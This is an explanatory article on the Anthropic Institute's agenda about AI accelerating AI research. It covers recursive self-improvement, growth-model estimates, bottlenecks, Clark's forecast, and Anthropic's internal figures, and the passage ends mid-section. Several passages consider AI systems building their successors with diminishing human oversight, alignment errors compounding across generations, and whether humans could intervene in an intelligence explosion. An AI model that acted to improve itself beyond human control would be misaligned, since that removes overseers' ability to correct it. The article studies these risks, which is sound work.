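# The Anthropic Institute's agenda on recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

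## What the agenda says about AI speeding up AI research

The Anthropic Institute is a research group inside Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. On 7 May 2026 it published *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, a short agenda of questions about the effects of powerful AI. One part concerns AI research itself. Engineers at AI companies now hand much of their own work to AI models. If that work makes the next models better, those models can take on more of it, and the cycle can repeat. Anthropic (2026) reports "early signs" that AI is helping to speed up AI research. It asks how to measure the speed-up, govern it, rehearse for a sudden burst of it and, if necessary, slow it down.

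### A research group inside the laboratory

Anthropic launched the Institute in March 2026 under co-founder Jack Clark, whose new title was Head of Public Benefit. It combined three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research, which tracks the effects on jobs and the wider economy. It had about 30 staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The three founding hires Anthropic named were to work on the rule of law, the economics of transformative AI, and connecting economic research with model training. None of them was assigned to study the pace of AI research, although the company said it was also working on forecasts of AI progress.

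Anthropic put such a group inside an AI company to give it access to internal information. In its launch statement, the company promises candid reports based on information that only the builders of the most advanced systems have. Anthropic has long argued that good safety research needs close contact with the newest models, and the agenda extends that argument to research on how those models affect society. The argument is strong for studying the pace of AI research, because an outsider can run a released model through a public test but cannot see how much of a laboratory's code the model writes, how many experiments its researchers now complete in a week, or whether the next model will arrive sooner as a result. The drawback is that company employees decide which internal figures to publish, and readers cannot know what they left out.

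The Institute's findings can also reach the company's board through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust as an independent body that could select and remove some of the company's directors, with that share due to grow into a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. Anthropic writes that they also advise the board and leadership on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. It reports that directors appointed by the Trust have made up a majority of the board since the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive.

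The Institute developed its agenda with the Trust and expects its work to become increasingly important to the trustees' thinking. But the agenda does not oblige the trustees, the board or the management to act if the Institute finds, for example, that AI research has doubled in speed. Anthropic writes that the Institute will shape company decisions and gives two examples, neither of which involves training a model more slowly. One is releasing data that the company would otherwise have kept to itself. The other is changing how it releases technology, as when analyses of cyber threats contributed to Project Glasswing, an effort to find security holes in important software.

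### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The terms "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" both go back to an argument by the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival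 depends on building one early, but most of its pages are about how brains and machines might represent meaning.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in Good's argument, in which an AI system designs and builds its own more capable successor, which then does the same. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* applied the term to a system that could design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet". One possible outcome is an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability that would occur if each improvement made the next one come sooner. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, Clark described it as AI systems suddenly starting to improve at blinding speed.

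Recursive self-improvement could occur without an intelligence explosion. If each model took a year to design its successor, for example, the process would continue at a steady pace. Good's starting point was also more demanding than necessary, because a system that outdid people only at AI research could still build its successor. Both recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion go well beyond what the Institute says it has seen so far, which is AI helping human researchers work faster.

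### The "AI-driven R&D" section

The agenda has four areas: how AI spreads through the economy, what threats it creates and how society can withstand them, how AI systems behave in actual use, and "AI-driven R&D". In the last area, the Institute says that scientists are giving more of their work to AI systems, and that more of this work proceeds with little active human oversight. In AI research specifically, increasingly powerful systems "may be used to help develop successor versions of themselves", which the Institute calls "AI-driven AI R&D".

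The Institute then suggests that AI's ability to speed up AI research may be a "natural dividend" of building more capable systems. It draws an analogy with hacking and biology. Making models better at writing code also made them better at breaking into computers, and progress in scientific ability may likewise bring the ability to help make biological weapons. Building AI is also complex technical work, so models that get better at such work in general may become good at building AI. If this is right, developers could automate AI research without aiming to, and a developer who wanted to avoid it would have to hold back progress on ordinary, profitable skills like programming.

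Some of AI's ability to do AI research may well be a by-product of general progress, as the word "dividend" suggests, but several companies were also funding it directly. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), an essay published in the newsletter Import AI three days before the agenda, points out that much of an AI researcher's day consists of jobs lasting a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and that general-purpose models had become able to do jobs of that length. The essay also describes deliberate efforts to automate research. OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, Anthropic was publishing work on automated researchers for AI safety, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research.

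The Institute is worried about speed. It writes that AI-driven AI research holds "the potential for significant danger", and that policymakers need to know how the rate of AI progress is changing and whether research might start to show a "compounding return". Savings compound when interest earns interest, and AI research would compound if better models did research that produced still better models, sooner than before. The agenda leaves open whether this will happen. Anthropic had been much surer two months earlier, when its launch statement for the Institute listed among the company's "core convictions" that AI development is accelerating and that its improvements compound over time. The two positions are compatible, because improvements may build on one another while people still do most of the research.

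Clark's essay explains the danger, which the agenda does not spell out. One of his worries is alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. If a method of aligning models is 99.9% accurate and each model uses it to align the next, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This calculation assumes that every generation loses the same fraction and that nobody corrects the errors in between. Engineers would presumably fix errors they could see, so the calculation matters most for errors that nobody can detect.

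The agenda lists four sets of questions under the heading "AI for AI R&D". The third is about telemetry, the data that a laboratory routinely collects about how its research gets done and how fast it moves, and the other three depend on it. The Institute asks how to measure the aggregate speed of AI research, what data and technical means that would take, and how such measures could give early warning of recursive self-improvement. Aggregate speed is hard to measure because a tool that halves the time it takes to write a program does not halve the time it takes to produce a better model if researchers spend the hours saved waiting for an experiment to finish. To be useful as a warning, the measure would also have to change before recursive self-improvement happens.

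On governance, the Institute asks how people can keep "meaningful visibility into and control over" AI systems that develop and improve themselves. On its home page, Anthropic asks more simply how humans stay in the loop. The Institute also asks, "What will eventually govern these systems?", and the choice of "what" over "who" seems deliberate. In its research area on AI systems in use, it asks how well AI can govern other AI, and which kinds of oversight people still do better or must do by law.

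The third subject is a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. The Institute has in mind a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scripted crisis and make the decisions it calls for. It wants the exercise to be one that "actually tests" how lab leaders, boards and governments make decisions. Elsewhere in the agenda, under threats, the Institute also asks whether a crisis involving AI would need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, perhaps linking a company to a state, or two companies to each other.

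The last topic is control of the acceleration. The Institute asks where anyone could step in to slow an intelligence explosion or change its course, and whether governments or companies should hold that power. It prefaces the second question with "Assuming humans can intervene", conceding that they might not be able to. These questions are separate from the "dials" it discusses under economics, which companies and governments might use to regulate how quickly industries adopt existing AI. The Institute offers no answers on any of the four topics, and no methods or deadlines for finding them.

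Two further questions are about AI in other sciences. The first is why AI speeds up some fields far more than others, and how that affects which human problems get solved first. The second is how to improve models in areas such as drug discovery and materials science, where the benefit to society is larger than the private profit that guides investment.

### How the press reported it

The agenda's introduction lists things the Institute can observe from inside Anthropic, including the changing work of software engineers and "early signs" that AI is "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". Axios, which had the agenda before publication, put this more strongly. Its column opened by stating that Anthropic was claiming "early signs" of AI "building itself". It then quoted the second half of the Institute's sentence, described it as "a process known as recursive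 self-improvement", and ended by calling it an "admission". The Institute's wording would also cover a programmer who finishes AI research work sooner with an AI assistant, which nobody would describe as a machine building itself.

The agenda uses the term "recursive self-improvement" twice, once in a promise to publish ideas about the implications of "potential" recursive self-improvement and once in the question about early warnings. "Intelligence explosion" also appears twice, both times in a question. The agenda gives no date or probability for either event. Axios reasoned that laboratories do not draw up fire drills for problems they believe to be decades away. That is a fair inference about the mood at Anthropic, but the Institute had only asked how to draw one up. The Russian outlet The Insider kept closer to the text in *НИИ Anthropic будет изучать влияние ИИ на экономику*, which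 presented the explosion as a possibility that the Institute meant to study.

Anthropic's competitor OpenAI made the stronger claim after Anthropic's June report, writing that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the statement. Anthropic had written in June that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

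### Clark's forecast

The forecast that circulated with the agenda comes from Clark's essay, in which Clark put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark defined this as an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end of the essay, Clark worded the forecast slightly differently, giving about a 60% chance of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) that can autonomously train a successor version of itself. Clark described to Axios a system that would go off and make a better version of itself when a person told it to.

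All three versions of the forecast predict an ability, so they would come true if a model could build its successor, whether or not a company let it. They do not predict an intelligence explosion, or specify how long the successor would take to build or how much better it would be. Axios shortened the forecast to a model "fully training its successor", which reads more like an event than an ability.

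Clark did not expect the ability in 2026 and, when pressed, gave it a 30% chance for 2027. Clark thought a demonstration with a smaller, weaker model might come within a year or two of the essay, because frontier models cost far more and need the work of many more people. If nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current way of building AI has some fundamental deficiency that people would have to invent a way to overcome.

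Clark's forecast rests mainly on public evidence, even though the institute he heads promotes its private evidence. Much of the public evidence concerns the length of task that models can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Clark cites figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showing that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Agents trailed human teams on PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent has to train a small language model to do better on a given test. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams had produced.

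Clark concluded that AI could already automate most of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. Clark was less certain about research, and the essay's argument depends on how much originality research needs. Clark held that the field mostly advances by making a system larger, seeing what breaks, repairing it and enlarging it again, which a capable but unoriginal model could do. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. Yet Clark also believed that some originality was necessary and that AI had not shown it in a major way as of May 2026, which is why the figure for 2027 was only half the figure for 2028. A reader who thinks rare ideas account for most of the progress would have reason to lower both figures. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, responded to Anthropic's June report by predicting "a longer journey than Anthropic expects".

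The forecast is Clark's own, and Anthropic did not adopt it in the agenda. Still, it was not far from the company's thinking. Several people Clark thanks for comments on the essay, including Holden Karnofsky and Avital Balwit, also commented on the June report.

### The promised publications and the charge of branding

The Institute promised to share three kinds of material:

- more detailed and more frequent data from the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's record of how people use AI and what it does to jobs, as an early signal of disruption;
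- research on which parts of society most need investment to withstand new security risks from AI;
- more detailed information about how work at Anthropic has sped up because of AI tools, with ideas about what recursive self-improvement could imply.

In the third item, the Institute undertook to describe a speed-up in its own work and to offer ideas, but it did not say which measurements it would release, how often, or who would check them. It did not promise to tell the public "when the machine starts building itself", as Axios paraphrased the item. In March, Anthropic had asked who in the world should be made aware if recursive self-improvement began, but the May agenda does not include that question. The company began to deliver on the third item quickly, with internal figures in the June report and a September estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads.

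Axios also called the agenda "a positioning play". The column argued that Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible AI laboratory, and that an institute with ties to its safety trust extends that brand ahead of the next product. Clark answered that the motivation "has always been: Tell the whole story", including both the risks and the possible abundance. But he also spoke of trying to get ahead of the next big question "and get Anthropic ahead of that", partly conceding the point. A company can believe its own warning that AI may soon do AI research and still gain from publishing it, because the warning also advertises the AI. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June report.

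The criticism grew harsher as Anthropic moved towards selling shares to the public. In June the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, replied that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take, and called this "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the share sale, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the timing had led observers to connect the company's safety advocacy with its valuation. Around the time of the stock-market debut, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, issued a statement titled "MisAnthropic". Its roughly ninety signatories accused Anthropic of calling for a slowdown while quietly dropping its own safety limits, according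 to Monitor.hr's *Čeka se da Claude sam sebi postane šef*.

These later charges concern the company's conduct more than the Institute's questions, and there is also evidence in the company's favor. In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered similar complaints by listing decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, including a delay to its Mythos model and strict filtering of biological content. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that the sacrifices were substantial but suspected that in several cases other considerations had forced the decision.

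## How the feedback loop works and what could hold it back

### One trip around the loop

AI research follows the usual cycle of experimental science. A researcher chooses a question, such as whether a different mix of training text would let a model learn more from the same computing power. An engineer writes the code to test it, and the laboratory runs experiments, often by training small models on the old mix and the new one. Someone then interprets the results and judges whether the difference is real and will hold in a much larger model. The ideas that survive go into the next large model, which can take three months or more to train, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory then uses the new model for research. If it is a better programmer or researcher than the last one, the next cycle should take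 less time or yield more.

Some rounds of the feedback loop are much shorter than this. A laboratory can improve an existing model with extra training, or rewrite the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, and use the result within days. Better chips take years because they require building factories and data centres. Most of the literature therefore concentrates on a "software intelligence explosion", in which better algorithms, data and code speed up progress while the stock of chips stays roughly the same.

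Other technologies also help to improve themselves, as when chip designers use computers that run on earlier chips. But people still do much of the work of designing chips, whereas a laboratory with a model as good as its researchers could run as many copies as its computing power allowed. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, estimated how many that would be. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and a model doing a day's worth of research work produces about 500,000. That gives 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. Today's leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than current models and that no chips would be used to serve paying customers.

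### The growth model

More researchers produce more progress, but progress also gets harder as they use up the easy ideas. Economists weigh these two effects with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general, and most writing on the intelligence explosion uses some version of it. Let A be the level of a laboratory's software, meaning how much it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be the research effort. Then:

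growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, then once the software is twice as good, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers.

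Now suppose that AI does all the research. If better software halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips. E then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up only if λ exceeds β. If the two are equal, A grows at a constant rate, and if β is larger, progress slows down even though AI does everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines able to design better machines may not lead to an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. I. J. Good had thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

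The gap between λ and β determines how much faster or slower each doubling of A is than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ − β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the previous one, so the second takes about 8.5 months. If λ − β is −0.5, each takes about 1.41 times as long, so the second takes about 17 months.

| Months needed for | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
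|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third doubling | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Fifth doubling | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 135 |

When λ − β is 0.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to about 41 months. Mathematically, A becomes infinite at that point.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects improvement to become infinite, since some limit would interfere first. Ord also shows that the infinity depends on treating improvement as continuous, as if AI benefited from each discovery instantly. Real laboratories go around the loop in separate trips. If each trip takes at least three months, only 13 fit into 41 months, and 13 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. To reach infinity, the trips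 would have to shorten towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, whereas the total for trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, grows without limit.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion is more likely to take the form of growth that keeps speeding up but never reaches infinity. People living through it might not notice the difference, because A can still rise enormously in a few years if each trip around the loop multiplies it by more than the last. Ord's more serious criticism is that, if A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally clever AI researchers, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". Nobody has yet modelled what happens when the researchers also become cleverer.

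### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually report the ratio of λ to β, which they call r. If r is above 1, progress speeds up after full automation. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The ranges with a 90% probability of containing the true value are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range is entirely above 1, so the other two include values at which progress would slow down.

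Chan and colleagues worked out what would follow from the average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of A would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they found that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. However, the average λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas the usual reasoning about duplicated work puts λ at 1 or below. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. Both timelines assume that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows progress.

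The data used to estimate r are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. Their figures also come from years in which laboratories were buying far more chips, so some of the progress they attribute to ideas may have come from computing power, which would make their estimates of r too high. Most estimates of r also leave out improvements that laboratories make after a model's main training, which would make the estimates too low. Ho and Whitfill blame the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models.

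Other attempts have not settled the matter. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* looked at several kinds of software, including computer chess, and found that regular measurements of progress were rare. Cunningham and colleagues instead compared growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort were each growing about threefold a year, which gives an r of 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. However, they had to guess part of the growth in effort.

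The research group Forethought has published more specific forecasts. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that full automation could cause one. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that such an explosion would be about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten. They called their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and feared that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence.

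Few people have worked on these numbers, and they often work together. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Whitfill co-wrote the one by Cunningham and colleagues. Agreement between their papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

All these estimates describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the loop is already strong enough to keep speeding up without adding people or chips, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

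They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Their data suggest that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the score. For each 1% gain to lead to another, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate the loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

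The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude models rose by 16 points from February 2025 to the release of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had multiplied their output by about four. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9% a point. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become about nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only the work that people do, not the experiments they need chips for, so the true return is likely to be lower still. But early models helped researchers very little and recent ones help a lot, so a point gained now is probably worth more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

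### Amdahl's law

The growth model treats research effort as a single quantity, although research consists of many tasks and some are harder to automate than others. The parts of a job that do not speed up limit the speed of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose that a project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90% of the work ten times as fast. That work now takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project finishes in 19 days, or 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the overall speedup cannot exceed ten times.

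At Anthropic, Claude already writes code faster than people can check it, so code review has become a bottleneck. Employees working with Claude also produce more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

Training can limit the pace in the same way. If a new model takes nine months of research followed by three months of training, and AI speeds up only the research, new models can arrive at most four times as often. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made both training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting shorter. That is true if a laboratory uses the gains to finish sooner, but laboratories have often preferred to train a more capable model in the same time.

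The limit in Amdahl's law also rises as AI takes over more of the tasks. When people do 10% of the work, the limit is ten times the original speed. When they do 5% it is twenty times, and when they do 1% it is a hundred. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a model in which every advance in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Chan and colleagues cite another model, covering both software and chips, in which fast enough automation leads to an explosion even though some tasks delay it. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult, or on how much those tasks would slow research.

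### Computing power for experiments

Most ideas for improving AI need testing, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If the company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, each could run very few experiments. They might make up for some of this by planning their experiments more carefully or working out in advance which ones would fail.

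In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used 27 observations of staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers there are. With an elasticity below 1, a software intelligence explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

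The two versions of the model gave opposite results. In the first, research needs computing power of any kind, and the elasticity is 2.58, so researchers can easily substitute for chips. In the second, research needs experiments close in size to the largest current model, and the elasticity is about zero, so researchers essentially cannot substitute for chips.

Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it, as companies do when they can replace an expensive input with a cheap one. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at that scale became more expensive. If those are the experiments that matter, laboratories were spending a growing share of their money on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they could not replace it with more researchers.

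Neither version is obviously right. Researchers do learn from models far smaller than the largest ones, because performance often improves in a regular way as models grow. But some discoveries do not fit this pattern. The transformer, for example, improves models trained with a lot of computing power much more than models trained with little. Whitfill and Wu also show that small experiments alone do not solve the problem. A laboratory that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many, but it gains this advantage only once. To solve the problem, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones.

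The weakest part of the study is its figure for research computing. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. Epoch AI's later estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments took nine times as much as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method uses only changes. If it changed a lot, the second result in particular could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. In a later paper with Cunningham, they call these earlier findings "inconclusive" and propose an experiment in which laboratories would give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much they would gain from twice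 the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Research taste

When chips are scarce, it is more valuable to know which experiments are worth running, a judgement researchers call taste. According to Anthropic, people are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. It admits that today's training methods may not be able to give AI the same judgement. If they can't, Claude might remain a capable assistant that never drives progress on its own.

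Anthropic answers, as Clark did in May, that most progress is incremental and big ideas arrive years apart. Claude is already very good at the incremental work. Anthropic also claims that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired research taste. People would spend most of their time setting directions, which is less than a tenth of the work, and Claude would do the rest.

Amdahl's law is a reason to doubt that last claim. If setting directions makes up 5% of the work and people keep doing it at the same speed, research can become at most 20 times as fast. That would be a very large speedup, but it would happen only once. For the acceleration to compound, the human share of the work would have to keep shrinking, or people would have to keep getting faster at their part.

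Big ideas may also matter more than one would expect from how few there are. Several years of incremental work may consist largely of using up what the last big idea made possible. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best arguments against acceleration, because AI systems that optimise algorithms on their own may quickly run into diminishing returns. They also think AI could make steady, measurable progress on benchmarks while contributing little to major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations.

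Anthropic's second, bolder argument is that taste may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. If so, the limit would be overcome. The company sees a first sign of this in its tests of Claude's research judgement, though it calls that evidence narrow. Chan and colleagues raise a related possibility, that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Millions of AI researchers without taste might then achieve less than the growth model suggests, because its equation counts researchers but not how good they are. For the same reason, AI researchers with taste could achieve more.

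### Work that is hard to check

AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer. In mathematics and programming, a model can try a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Parts of AI research are also easy to check. If a model rewrites a piece of training code, timing the new version shows whether it runs faster. It is harder to tell whether a new neural network design will be better in the long run, or whether a model has become wiser or merely better at tests.

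Cunningham and colleagues expect this difference to produce "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, training still costs half as much as before, and the spurt ends. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, whereas some algorithms have improved by a factor of hundreds.

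AI could also get better and better at improving its own algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials by computation, while making slow progress in messier fields. Training data could reinforce the pattern. Chan and colleagues write that internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028, so models will increasingly need to learn from their own attempts. Those attempts produce results within minutes in programming, but may require slow and expensive laboratory work in biology.

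### Slow change outside the laboratory

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say they believe that advanced AI will transform society, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace more than progress in AI itself. They contrast this with the view, common among the heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The essay announces the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit that will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement, among other things.

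Their main argument is about the effects of AI, so it does not rule out rapid acceleration inside a laboratory. Models could become far more capable in a year while hospitals and courts carried on much as before. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or hold an election sooner than the constitution allows.

Slow adoption of AI by businesses can also hold back the laboratories themselves, because they pay for computing power with revenue and with money from investors who expect revenue. Local opposition also limits computing power. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after protests from residents, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist. A software intelligence explosion would largely avoid these limits if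 it could do without new chips, but that depends on how much computing power experiments need, which is unresolved.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In its June report, Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. More data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or the world might run short of chips and electricity. Today's AI would still spread through the economy and change it considerably. Anthropic thinks this scenario is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same rising curve, with no sign of levelling off. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because research judgement is among the hardest abilities to measure and, as Anthropic notes, apparently exponential growth may turn out to be an S-curve, which rises steeply before it flattens.

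In the second scenario, AI does most of the work of AI development while people continue to choose the directions and judge the results. Efficiency gains compound, and a company of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic considers this the most likely future, although it expects bottlenecks such as code review to keep appearing. Whether the gains would keep compounding depends on how fast organisations can remove those bottlenecks, and Anthropic thinks that removing them quickly may become an organisation's most important skill.

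In the third scenario, full recursive self-improvement, people would mostly oversee and check the work of a "virtual lab" run by AI. Anthropic calls this plausible if the technical trends continue and AI acquires the kind of ingenuity behind major human discoveries, but gives no probability. The pace of progress would then depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI found ways to use it more efficiently. Removing people from the loop would lift the limit set by their share of the work, but progress could still slow if ideas became harder to find faster than the AI workforce grew.

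## The early signs Anthropic reported from its own work

The agenda mentioned "early signs" that AI was speeding up AI research, but gave no figures. Anthropic published some about four weeks later in *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro. They divide building a model into engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Most of their figures describe how much of this work Claude does, or how well it does it. Two, the volume of code per engineer and a staff poll, are meant to measure how much more people produce, but none of the figures measures how much sooner the next model will arrive.

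Nolan noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public when it released these figures. Clark and Favaro still disclose most of the serious weaknesses in their evidence, though often in footnotes.

### Claude's share of the code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, meaning accepted into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, the programming agent it sells. Anthropic counts the lines that went into production and that it can trace to Claude in its records. This method may understate Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and ordinary software generated some of the remaining lines.

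Executives had been giving higher figures for months. Amodei put the share at 90% in October 2025, according to Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said it was "pretty much 100%" across the rest of the company, as Fortune (2026) reported. The apparent fall of almost 20 points between January and May is probably due to people counting different things. Anthropic explains that its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covers only production code.

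Mint quoted Amodei as saying that if Claude writes 90% of the code, engineers can concentrate on the hardest 10% and end up "10 times more productive". By Amdahl's law, this would be true only if Claude's part took no time and the last 10% of the lines took 10% of the time the whole job used to take. But the hardest lines take longer than the others, and someone has to instruct Claude and check what it wrote. An engineer who spends as long checking 100 lines as it once took to type them saves no time.

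### Code per engineer

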